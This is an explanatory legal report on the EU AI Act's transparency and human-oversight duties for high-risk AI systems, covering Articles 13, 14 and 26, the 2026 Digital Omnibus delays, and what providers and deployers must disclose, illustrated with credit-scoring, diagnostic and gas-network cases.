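# Transparency and human-oversight duties for high-risk AI under the EU AI Act, and liability for harm to third parties

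## Whom the high-risk rules bind, whom they protect and when they apply

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, in force since 1 August 2024. It sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and leaves most systems alone. High-risk systems fall in between, and companies may sell and use them only under strict conditions. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview for the general public, include software that sorts job applications, scores exams, rates borrowers or assists in robotic surgery.

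Two of the conditions address the mistakes such systems make. Article 13 requires the company that markets a system to tell the organisation using it what the system cannot do. Article 14 requires the same company to build the system so that people can oversee it. But the people harmed by mistakes often belong to neither organisation. In July 2026, a second law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed both duties and partly changed which systems count as high-risk.

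### Prevention and compensation

Restaurant hygiene rules work similarly. An inspector can close a dirty kitchen before anyone falls ill, and can fine the owner. A guest who falls ill gets none of that fine and has to claim damages from the restaurant under different rules, usually in a civil court.

The AI Act regulates high-risk systems through compliance checks before and after they reach the market. Before a company markets a high-risk system, it must show in a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. Afterwards, a market surveillance authority, the public body that checks compliance, can investigate, order corrections and take the system off the market, even if nobody has been harmed. Member States must set penalties, and fines for breaching the main high-risk duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

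Liability starts from the harm. The injured person, or an insurer standing in that person's place, has to identify someone who owes compensation and prove what the applicable law requires. Compensation goes to the claimant, whereas fines go to public funds. Under the Act, fines concerning systems that the AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises directly go into the European Union's general budget.

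A company can also breach the Act for years by neglecting its paperwork without hurting anyone. Conversely, suppose that software for reading scans finds the tumour in 95 of 100 patients who have one, and its instructions state that figure accurately. The software may meet every requirement of the Act and still miss cancer in the other five patients. If anyone owes those five compensation, the obligation must come from national tort law, data protection law or the EU's rules on defective products rather than the Act.

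### Providers, deployers and third parties

The Act divides its duties mainly between providers and deployers. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended text, gives the current definitions. A provider is a person, company or public body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, whether or not it charges. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses a system under its own authority, except in a purely personal, non-professional activity.

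An organisation can be both provider and deployer, because "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use. A bank that builds its own scoring software and runs it under its own name holds both roles. The rules also cover providers outside the Union that sell into it, and foreign providers and deployers whose system's output is used in the Union. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

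Under Article 25, a company also becomes the provider if it puts its own name on another company's high-risk system, substantially modifies such a system, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system in a way that makes it high-risk. The original provider is then no longer the provider but must help the new one, and the Digital Omnibus specified that this help includes technical documentation and access for testing. An original provider that clearly ruled out converting its system into a high-risk one does not have to help.

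For liability purposes, a third party is anyone harmed who is neither the provider nor the deployer. (The Act uses the term for independent testing bodies and component suppliers.) Some third parties are decision subjects, people about whom an organisation makes a decision with the system's help. Others are bystanders, whom the system harms although nobody was deciding anything about them. Decision subjects at least learn that there was a decision, while bystanders may never find out that software played a part in the accident.

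The Act's closest term for a third party is "affected person". Article 2 applies the Regulation to affected persons located in the Union, as well as to providers, deployers, importers, distributors and others. Article 3 defines more than sixty terms but not this one, so it is unclear whether it covers only people whom a system assesses or also others who suffer the consequences of its use. The definition of "serious incident" offers some support for the wider reading, since it includes any death or serious harm to health to which a malfunction leads "directly or indirectly", whoever the victim is. The label alone confers little, and what an affected person can demand depends on the individual articles that grant rights.

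### Three cases

Three invented cases put people into these positions.

A bank uses a credit-scoring system from a software company. The system wrongly marks an applicant as likely to default, and the bank refuses the loan.

A hospital runs diagnostic software on a patient's scan, and the software misses a tumour. The radiologist accepts the output, and the patient goes home untreated.

A gas company uses an AI system to keep the pressure in its network within safe limits, and the system misreads a sensor. A pipe explodes and injures a passer-by.

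Each case involves a model error, meaning a wrong output from a system that the deployer uses as intended. The bank, the hospital and the gas company are deployers, and the firms that sold them the software are providers. The radiologist, who oversees the software for the hospital, is neither. The loan applicant and the patient are decision subjects, and the passer-by is a bystander.

### Two routes into the high-risk class

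Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses of AI in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The list includes assessing a person's creditworthiness, which covers the bank's system, and use as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, which covers the gas company's system. Providers of Annex III systems other than biometric ones carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so no outside body examines a credit-scoring system before it goes on sale.

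The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date, uses the term "product safety route" for AI covered by the product laws listed in Annex I. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk by this route if it meets two conditions. It must be a safety component of a product that one of these laws covers, or be such a product itself, and that law must require an independent body to assess the product's conformity. The hospital's diagnostic software is covered by this route because it is itself a medical device, and EU device law generally requires an independent assessment for such software. Adding AI to a product does not by itself make an independent assessment necessary. Where a product law lets manufacturers rely on recognised technical standards instead, they can still do so.

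The AI Act's requirements apply directly to high-risk AI systems in products under the laws in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. For products under the laws in Section B, such as cars, trains and aircraft, the AI system still counts as high-risk, but almost none of the Act applies, so the requirements have to be set through the product law.

Both routes use the term "safety component", which the Digital Omnibus redefined. Under the amended Article 3(14), a component qualifies if it has a safety function, meaning that it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or to property, or if its failure or malfunction may endanger health and safety or property. The change was meant to narrow the class. In recital 7 of the explanatory preamble, the European Union reasoned that the old wording risked covering too much, and that it is for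 the provider to determine whether its system has a safety purpose.

Under Article 6(1a), a system is not a safety component if it is used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Under Article 6(1b), however, a system whose failure would endanger health and safety qualifies regardless. The second rule is the valuable one for bystanders because it does not depend on how the provider describes its product. A pressure-control system marketed as an energy-saving tool is still a safety component if its failure could burst a pipe.

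The gas company's system very probably counts as a safety component, though Recital 55 of the original Act leaves some doubt. It describes safety components of infrastructure as parts that protect the infrastructure but are not needed for it to function, and a pressure regulator arguably both protects the gas network and is needed for it to function. But recitals guide interpretation and are not binding, and the same recital lists water-pressure monitoring as an example of a safety component.

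A system on the Annex III list can still escape the class. Article 6(3) exempts it if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, which is the case when it does one of four limited things:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment absent proper review;
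- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

The exception never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning one that automatically evaluates personal aspects such as their economic situation. A credit-scoring system does this, so the bank's supplier cannot rely on the exception.

Providers make this judgement themselves. They must document it before marketing the system and register the system in an EU database, and authorities can ask to see the assessment. The Digital Omnibus kept these requirements, but under it the database entry no longer includes the provider's summary of its reasons or the list of countries where the system is on sale. Outsiders therefore have less information for checking whether a provider has wrongly exempted its system.

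### When the duties apply

As of December 2026, the high-risk duties do not yet bind anyone. The rules on classification, the requirements for systems and the duties of providers and deployers will apply to Annex III systems, such as those of the bank and the gas company, from 2 December 2027, sixteen months after the original date of 2 August 2026. They will apply to Annex I systems, such as the hospital's, from 2 August 2028, twelve months after the original date of 2 August 2027.

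The European Union justified the delay on the grounds that both the technical standards that tell providers how to comply and the national authorities that are to supervise them were late. It reasoned that starting on time would have raised compliance costs without justification. CADE's *EU Council agrees position to simplify implementation of AI rules* reported that the Commission had suggested a delay of up to sixteen months. Parliament voted on 16 June 2026, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) announced, and the Council followed on 29 June. The Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old rules for Annex III systems would have begun to apply.

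Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market or in service before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The Digital Omnibus clarified that this exemption covers a type and model, so if one unit was lawfully on the market in time, later units of the same type and model are exempt too. A provider that sells its credit-scoring system to a single bank in November 2027 can therefore sell the same version to other banks in 2031 without meeting the high-risk duties. This gives providers a reason to launch early and change little. It also means that someone refused a loan years after the start date may have been assessed by a system to which Articles 13 and 14 never applied.

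Parties will dispute how much change is "significant". Recital 177 of the original Act equates the term with "substantial modification", which Article 3 defines as a change that the initial conformity assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. An old system never went through an assessment under the Act, so there is nothing to measure the change against. It is unclear whether retraining a model on new data counts as a significant change.

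Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply with the high-risk rules by 2 August 2030, even if the systems' design stays the same. A welfare office's scoring system will therefore come under the rules by that date, while a private bank's equally old system may still be exempt.

### Machinery, medical devices and other products

For some products, these dates are incomplete because the legislators are moving AI requirements out of the AI Act and into product law. The Digital Omnibus has already done this for machinery, including industrial robots, by moving the Machinery Regulation from Section A of Annex I to Section B. The Commission must now add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's requirements for the system, including transparency and human oversight, and its rules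 on quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The list doesn't include the deployer's duties under Article 26, so a factory's robot should still come with a design that people can oversee, but the AI Act will no longer oblige the factory to assign a competent person to oversee it.

For products that remain in Section A, the new Article 2(13) allows a more limited adjustment. Where a product law already protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well as the AI Act, the Commission can limit the matching requirement in Articles 9 to 15 or 17 to 25 of the Act, as long as overall protection does not fall. These ranges include Articles 13 and 14 but not the duties of deployers in Article 26. The Commission must specify the products and the limits by 2 August 2027, and Parliament or the Council can block the result.

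Medical devices nearly followed machinery into Section B. Parliament proposed deleting Section A and moving its contents to Section B, and the Council of the EU (2026) listed the proposal among the topics of the April 2026 negotiations. MedTech Europe, the industry's association, said the plan's attraction was that it would give manufacturers a single compliance route. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), a campaign paper, objected that devices would keep the high-risk label but lose any meaningful obligations. The Council wanted the AI Act's requirements to keep applying alongside the device rules, and devices stayed in Section A. Team-NB, an association of the bodies that certify devices, thought developers would have had the same duties either way, since the requirements would otherwise have moved into the device rules.

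That reassurance holds only if somebody moves them, and a separate, pending reform makes this less certain. The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (2025), published on 16 December 2025, would revise the device regulations and amend Annex I of the AI Act. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*, it would move medical devices into Section B, so the high-risk requirements would no longer apply to them, though the Commission could adopt specific rules later. The Commission must adopt such rules for machinery by a deadline, but it could choose whether to adopt them for devices, so on this proposal Health Action International's worry is the better founded of the two views.

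The reform of the device rules is not yet law. Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, expected the overlap between those rules and the AI Act to be settled mainly through it. In June 2026 the Council had only reached a progress report, according to the Council of the EU's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026). RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee has since approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's text. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the full Parliament would vote in December. The Council adopted its own negotiating position on 8 December 2026. The same day, the TÜV-Verband, the German association of technical inspection bodies, warned in *Medizinprodukte* that this position would mean fewer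 independent checks and lower safety requirements for AI. The AI Act's requirements will apply directly to new diagnostic software from 2 August 2028 unless the reform passes and removes them.

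## What providers must disclose about a system's limitations, and to whom

Article 13 requires the provider to build a system whose output the deployer can understand, and to supply written instructions that describe how well the system works and where it fails. The Digital Omnibus delayed these duties but did not change their wording. The European Commission's *Article 13*, a page of its online edition of the Act, gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. The article covers only what deployers need to know and does not require anyone to inform a loan applicant, a patient or a passer-by.

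### Output that a deployer can interpret

Under Article 13(1), a high-risk system must operate transparently enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. VDE's *Transparency requirements for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), a guide from a German engineering association, borrows a definition from a technical report on software testing, in which transparency is the level of access to the algorithm and the data. That definition fits Article 13 badly, because a bank with access to every parameter of a scoring model may still not know whether a score of 62 is good or bad. A page of plain explanation could make that clear without revealing any code.

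The same paragraph ties the degree of transparency to the duties that providers and deployers have elsewhere in the Act. A hospital must monitor its diagnostic software and assign someone to oversee it, so the provider must tell it enough to do both. Patients benefit only indirectly, when the hospital uses this information to protect them.

### What the instructions for use must contain

Article 13(2) requires the instructions for use, whether digital or on paper, to be concise, complete, correct, clear and comprehensible to deployers. Concision and completeness can conflict. A company that tested its diagnostic software on forty models of scanner could report forty sets of results or one average, and the article does not specify which. Recital 72 of the original Act recommends including examples, for instance of a system's limitations and of uses that the provider rules out.

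Article 13(3) lists the minimum content. Some of it is ordinary product information, such as the provider's name and contact details, the hardware the system needs, its expected lifetime, and its maintenance and software updates. The provider must also describe the human oversight measures, any changes to the system that it had planned at the first conformity assessment and, where relevant, how to collect and read the system's logs. A bank whose supplier intends to retrain the model every quarter, for example, would learn from the entry on planned changes that next year's system may perform differently from the one it bought.

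In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of the Act is administrative in this way. They split Articles 9 to 15 into 87 requirements, and four raters with backgrounds in AI engineering and research sorted them. Only a minority of the requirements directly addressed a source of risk specific to AI, and most concerned procedures and documents. But the count gives a requirement to provide a contact address the same weight as a requirement to provide an accuracy figure, so it is a poor measure of how much the rules protect people.

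The entries on limitations begin with the system's intended purpose. The provider must also state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that it found in testing and that the deployer can expect, and which metrics it used. It must add any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect these levels. For the hospital's software, this might be a scanner of a type missing from the training data. For the bank's, it might be a recession, because the model was trained on data from borrowers who still had their jobs.

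Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout their life, and providers to declare that level and the metrics in the instructions, but it sets no minimum figure. The provider also chooses the metric, and this choice can make a system look much better or worse.

Providers must separately disclose circumstances that may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, either in normal use or under reasonably foreseeable misuse. These risks can arise even when the system is as accurate as the provider promised. For example, a radiologist might skip looking at a scan because the software found nothing, or a bank might use a score meant for consumer loans to assess small businesses.

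The provider should already know these circumstances from the risk management that Article 9 requires. Under that article, it must first remove or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible, then add controls for those it cannot remove, and also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The provider must judge the remaining, or residual, risk to be acceptable.

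The Commission's 2021 proposal included a sentence requiring providers to communicate residual risks to users, which the final Act dropped. The provider must describe the circumstances that may lead to risk, but Article 13 does not require it to explain why it found the remaining risk acceptable. A hospital can therefore learn from the accuracy figures that the software misses five tumours in 100 without learning why the provider accepted that rate.

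### "Where applicable" and "when appropriate"

Four of the seven entries on a system's characteristics and limitations are qualified. Providers must describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, and give guidance on interpreting that output, only "where applicable". Whether these entries apply is mostly a question of fact. If the software can show which part of a scan led to its result, the provider must say so in the instructions. The entry on explaining output does not itself require the provider to build such a function, although a system whose output nobody can interpret would fail Article 13(1) anyway.

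The provider has more discretion over disclosing the system's performance for specific persons or groups, and specifications for input data or other relevant information about the data used in training and testing, because the article requires these only "when appropriate". It does not define when such information is appropriate, so the provider decides first, and an authority may later disagree.

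Group figures seem appropriate for any system that scores or diagnoses people, unless the groups are too small for reliable numbers. Providers now have less reason to object that they do not know the ethnic origin or health of the people in their test data. Article 4a, inserted by the Digital Omnibus, lets them process such sensitive data under strict safeguards if they cannot otherwise detect and correct bias effectively.

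Even on a generous reading, the group entry also covers only groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used. The passer-by in the gas explosion is not in such a group, because the pressure-control system assesses pipes and sensors rather than people. Bystanders have to rely on the entry about risks to health and safety.

### An accurate system that is usually wrong about the people it flags

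An example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose 100,000 people apply for loans and 5,000 of them would default. The bank's system flags 80% of those 5,000 as likely defaulters, but it also flags 10% of the 95,000 who would repay.

| | Would default | Would repay | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 4,000 | 9,500 | 13,500 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 85,500 | 86,500 |
| Total | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |

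The system correctly classifies 4,000 defaulters and 85,500 good borrowers, so its accuracy is 89.5%. Yet 9,500 of the 13,500 people it flags, or 70%, would have repaid. A rule that flagged nobody would be 95% accurate but useless to the bank.

If the bank refuses everyone flagged, it turns away more than two good borrowers for each default it avoids. That may still be profitable, because a lender usually loses far more on a default than it earns on a repaid loan. The bank therefore has no strong reason of its own to worry about the 9,500.

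Article 13 is better read as requiring the provider to disclose more than "89.5% accurate" and how it measured this. A credit officer who knows only that figure will probably assume that a flag is right about nine times in ten, when it is right about three times in ten. That officer cannot interpret the output, although Article 13(1) requires that they be able to, and instructions that leave this misunderstanding uncorrected are hardly complete. On a narrower reading, the accuracy figure and the method would be enough, because the article names no particular metric and does not mention false alarms. No authority has yet had to enforce either reading, since the duty does not apply yet.

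Publishing both error rates would help, but the bank would still have to work out what share of flags are wrong, which depends on how many applicants would default. At a lender where 20,000 out of 100,000 would default, the same system would flag 16,000 defaulters and 8,000 good borrowers, so only a third of its flags would be wrong. Its accuracy would fall only slightly, from 89.5% to 88%. A provider that wants deployers to understand a flag has to tell them what share of applicants its figures assume would default.

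The bank will notice the 1,000 defaulters the system missed, because they got loans and stopped paying. But it cannot easily identify the 9,500 by itself, because it never sees whether the people it refused would have repaid. The provider has a similar difficulty if its test data come only from loans that banks granted in the past, and the instructions should disclose this limitation too.

The errors may also affect some groups more than others. Suppose 5,000 of the good borrowers are recent immigrants with short credit histories, and the system flags 1,500 of them. It would then flag 30% of this group and about 9% of the other good borrowers, while overall accuracy would still be 89.5%. Only the group figures would reveal the difference. If the difference pointed to discrimination, the provider would also have to describe the circumstances behind it as a risk to fundamental rights. That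 requirement is not qualified by "when appropriate".

The likely readers are the bank staff who buy the system and check its compliance, and perhaps the credit officers who use it. Article 13 does not require the bank to show any of these figures to the applicant.

### The file for the authorities

Providers must give a fuller account of a system's limitations in the technical documentation that Article 11 requires. They must prepare this file before marketing the system so that national authorities and the independent bodies that assess products can check compliance. Annex IV lists the contents, including testing procedures and results, metrics, foreseeable sources of risk and accuracy for specific groups.

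The instructions for use must report accuracy for specific groups only "when appropriate". Annex IV, which lists the contents of the technical documentation, omits those words, although it requires each item only as far as it applies to the system. A provider of credit-scoring software might therefore have to record in the documentation that the system wrongly flags 30% of creditworthy immigrants, but conclude that the instructions need not mention it. The bank using the software has no general right to see the documentation. Because providers of such software assess their own conformity, outsiders might never read it unless an authority requests it.

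Smaller companies can simplify how they present the documentation. The EU's Digital Omnibus extended this option to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise. The Commission must draw up a form for the simplified documentation.

### From the model supplier to the deployer

Many providers build on another company's models and can disclose only what they know about them. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model, tool or component in it to specify, in a written agreement, the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers that offer tools or components to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless they offer a general-purpose AI model, which can perform many different tasks. Article 53 separately requires providers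 of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on those models.

In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with developers and compliance staff at a bank to turn Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into questions for a provider whose recruitment software uses another company's language model to read CVs, score applicants and draw up a shortlist. The provider is responsible for the software's compliance, but the model supplier has some of the evidence the provider needs. Trade secrecy can prevent the provider from getting details of a closed model, and even an open model's workings may be too hard to understand.

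Punzi and colleagues argue that when such gaps leave a provider unable to explain the model, the employer struggles to oversee the software and the job applicant bears the consequences. They analyse one deliberately difficult set-up and do not measure how often suppliers withhold what providers need. A provider can test the finished software and report its error rates without the supplier's help, but it will find it much harder to foresee when the model will fail if it does not know how the supplier trained it.

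The second transfer of information happens when another company repurposes a system and becomes its new provider. Suppose one company sells a general tool for sorting documents, and another turns it into credit-scoring software. The EU's Digital Omnibus added information about "known limitations and failure modes" to the help that the first company owes the second. If the first company knows that its tool misreads scanned payslips, it must tell the second.

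The word "known" limits this clause. Article 13 also covers foreseeable circumstances, but this clause does not expressly require the first company to investigate how its tool might fail in a use it never planned. The first company can also rule out such a conversion in advance in its terms of sale, and the new provider may then not get the information it needs where the new use differs from what the company tested. The new provider's own duties stay the same, so it must then find the failures itself or give up the project.

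The Digital Omnibus extended the maximum fines for the main high-risk duties to both of these duties, under Article 25(2) and (4). A supplier that ignores a provider's questions will therefore risk a fine as well as a contractual dispute. But the effect of the fines under Article 25(4) depends on the agreement, and a small provider negotiating with a large model company may have to accept the terms it is offered.

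### What reaches the public

The Act requires providers to disclose a system's limitations to deployers in the instructions for use, but it does not require deployers to pass this information on. Articles 26 and 86 entitle some affected people to a notice or an explanation, but not to the instructions.

Article 71 provides for a mostly public, searchable EU database of high-risk systems. Providers of many of the systems listed in Annex III must upload their instructions for use to it. Once the duties apply, a refused loan applicant could in principle look up the scoring system there and read the same instructions as the bank. The Digital Omnibus left this requirement in place.

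In practice, the applicant needs to know which product to look for, and private banks do not have to record in the database which systems they use. The provider also wrote the instructions for professionals. If the instructions give only the 89.5% figure, the applicant will get the same false impression as the credit officer.

The database would not help the other two victims. Providers register systems for critical infrastructure, such as the gas company's, at national level. Systems that are high-risk only because they belong to a regulated product, such as the hospital's software, do not have to be in the database. Systems for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a section closed to the public.

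### Being told that it is AI

Article 50 also requires transparency, including towards the public. It has applied since 2 August 2026, whether or not a system is high-risk, while Article 13 does not yet apply. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*, providers must inform people who are interacting with an AI system and put machine-readable marks on AI-generated or manipulated content. Deployers must tell people about deep fakes, some AI-generated texts on matters of public interest, and systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric features.

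Article 50's transparency duties do not cover how often a system errs. If a bank takes loan applications through a chatbot, the article generally entitles the applicant to know that the chatbot is a machine. It does not cover the scoring system that then recommends a refusal, because that system does not interact with the applicant. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, are also confined to Article 50.

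### Standards and guidelines

The Act largely leaves it to technical standards and European Commission guidelines to define how much disclosure is "sufficient" or "appropriate" under Article 13. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are writing the standards. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this presumption applies only after the Commission has reviewed the published standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal.

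The relevant draft was originally a single document covering logging, transparency and human oversight, and ISS, Serbia's standards institute, still describes the first part, prEN 18229-1, that way in its entry. The committee has since divided these subjects among three parts. The first, CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), now covers only logging. It went out for comment in May 2026 and was not final in June. Smith (2026) points out in *Two standards, one architecture* that this part serves Article 12, on record-keeping.

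Part 2 now covers transparency. StandICT.eu's catalogue entry, *AI trustworthiness framework*, describes it as containing requirements and guidance for no particular sector. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed all three parts as still in development in July 2026, and VDE called Part 2 a draft in November. Part 3, on human oversight, was open for public comment in Germany until 7 October, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The risk management standard, which is relevant to how providers judge residual risk, went out for comment in May as CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

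EN 18286, a standard on quality management, is further along. It has been published, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October 2026 as the date it took effect as a harmonised standard. The standard covers how a provider organises its work, so it does not settle which error rates belong in the instructions.

The transparency standard may answer that question only in part. A standard for all sectors can require providers to report false alarms and missed cases separately, but it can hardly set a limit on how many borrowers may be wrongly refused. CEN and CENELEC (2025) also adopted a faster, exceptional procedure under which a draft that passes the comment stage can skip the final vote, with the comments left for the next version. If they use it here, the first transparency standard could be published with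 unresolved objections.

The Commission's guidelines are the other source of detail. Article 96 requires it to issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15 and Article 25, and the amended text adds Article 26, on deployers. The amended text sets no deadline for these, although guidance on combining the requirements with product law is due by 1 August 2027. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, help companies decide whether a system is high-risk. The part on general principles, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), leaves compliance with the requirements to later guidelines.

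Guidelines do not bind the courts, and a provider may depart from a harmonised standard if it can show that it meets Article 13 another way.

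## What human oversight requires

Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to make human oversight possible, and Article 26 requires the deployer to assign people who can carry it out. Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that these people must catch.

### Whose risks count

Article 14(1) requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, including their interface tools, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*, text as of 27 July 2026). Under Article 14(2), this oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the other requirements. For example, if diagnostic software still misses five tumours in 100 after careful design and testing, the radiologist should find some of those five.

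The paragraph does not limit the risks to those facing the deployer and its staff, so its purpose includes protecting the patient and the passer-by. The refused loan applicant's position is less clear. The applicant loses money or an opportunity rather than their health, so they have to point to a fundamental right, such as protection against discrimination. That is harder if the system misjudged them at random. But legislators listed credit scoring as high-risk because they saw it as a threat to fundamental rights, which is a reason to include every applicant. National tort law determines whether this purpose helps an injured person claim damages.

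Oversight must also address reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. If a radiologist misuses the software by skipping scans it has cleared, the person misusing it is also the overseer who should catch the misuse.

### Two types of measure and five abilities

Under Article 14(3), a provider may use one or both of two types of oversight measure. Where technically feasible, it can build measures into the system, such as an alarm that sounds when two pressure sensors give conflicting readings. It can also identify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as having a second radiologist read certain scans. The measures must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. A provider of diagnostic software has therefore probably done too little if its only measure is an instruction that "a qualified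 person must check all results".

Article 14(4) lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
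- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure.

A person can override an output only if they see it. In the recruitment set-up that Punzi and colleagues analysed, recruiters decide from the software's shortlist. If they never open the files below the cut-off, they can reject a shortlisted candidate but cannot rescue one whom the software wrongly excluded. Oversight then mainly corrects errors in a candidate's favour and fails the rejected applicants.

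The words "safe state" matter most for physical systems. Cutting the power to the gas company's pressure controller would stop the software, but it might leave a valve open. The provider has to work out in advance which valve positions are safe and make sure the valves end up in them when the system stops.

### What "enabled" leaves out

Under Article 14(4), the provider must supply the system so that overseers are "enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to understand and monitor it, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, decide not to use it or override its output, and intervene in or stop its operation. A credit-scoring system would fail this test if overseers could not interpret its scores or could not override them. But if a radiologist has the necessary information and an override function and still accepts a wrong result, the provider may have complied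 fully.

The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" lets the provider adapt the five abilities to the system. Software that ranks job applications over several days, for example, has little need for an emergency stop. But the phrase does not limit Article 14(1), so a provider cannot use it to argue that its system needs no effective oversight.

The word "effectively" in that paragraph is the best argument for requiring some standard of results. If tests showed that radiologists missed almost every tumour the software missed, it would be hard to argue that people could oversee the software effectively. But the Act sets no threshold. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, a paper on types of human involvement in AI, Baum and Laux (2026) say that specifying one is difficult because there is no objective measure of "safe enough" and much depends on the people and the setting.

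If the radiologist finds two of the five tumours the software misses, three tumours in 100 are still missed. The combined result could even be worse than the software alone if the radiologist often overrides correct findings. The provider must declare the software's accuracy, but Articles 13 to 15 do not expressly require anyone to measure how the software and the radiologist perform together. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to assess the oversight measures needed, but it does not mention the share of the software's errors that the overseer catches.

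Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, argues that Article 14 requires people to be capable of effective oversight, while regulators can observe only procedure, such as whether a deployer assigned and trained someone. He is right that procedure is a poor substitute for capability, but capability can also be observed if a deployer plants errors in test files and counts how many its staff find.

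### Two people for remote biometric identification

Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a database of wanted people. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. One-to-one checks, such as unlocking a phone with a face, do not count as remote identification.

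Two reviewers will tend to make the same mistakes, because both look at the same blurred picture and know that the software found a match. If their mistakes were unrelated and each wrongly confirmed one false match in ten, both would confirm only one in a hundred. The actual gain from a second reviewer will be smaller, particularly if that person can see the first one's answer. Recital 73 of the original Act allows the operator of the system to be one of the two reviewers.

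The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A stadium operator therefore cannot use this exception, which covers settings where a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border. The rest of Article 14 still applies in those settings, and Article 26(10) bars police from basing a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the output of a system that identifies people from recorded material.

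### What the deployer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. The deployer must take technical and organisational measures to ensure that it uses the system according to the instructions. It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. A credit officer who has an override button but needs a manager's signature for each use arguably lacks the necessary authority. Article 26(3) leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures, and the Act does not prescribe a number of staff.

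A deployer must ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. A bank that feeds small-business accounts into a model for consumer loans breaches this duty. The gas company breaches it less clearly if a broken sensor reports the wrong pressure, because the data are relevant but false, and the paragraph does not expressly require them to be correct. The company would more likely have breached the instructions, if they told it to test its sensors.

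The deployer must monitor the system on the basis of the instructions. If it has reason to think that even correct use may create a risk under Article 79, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. Such a risk must exceed what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose, so one missed tumour will rarely be enough if the instructions state that the software misses five in 100. A hospital that discovers the software missed 20 of the last 100 tumours should stop using it. The deployer also has a separate duty to report a serious incident, first to the provider immediately and then to the importer or distributor and the authorities.

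If financial services law already regulates a bank's internal governance, the bank fulfils the monitoring duty by complying with those rules. This exception refers only to monitoring, so the bank should still have to suspend a dangerous system and report it.

Deployers must also keep any automatically generated logs they control. They must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 19 sets the same minimum for logs that the provider controls, for example because the software runs on its servers.

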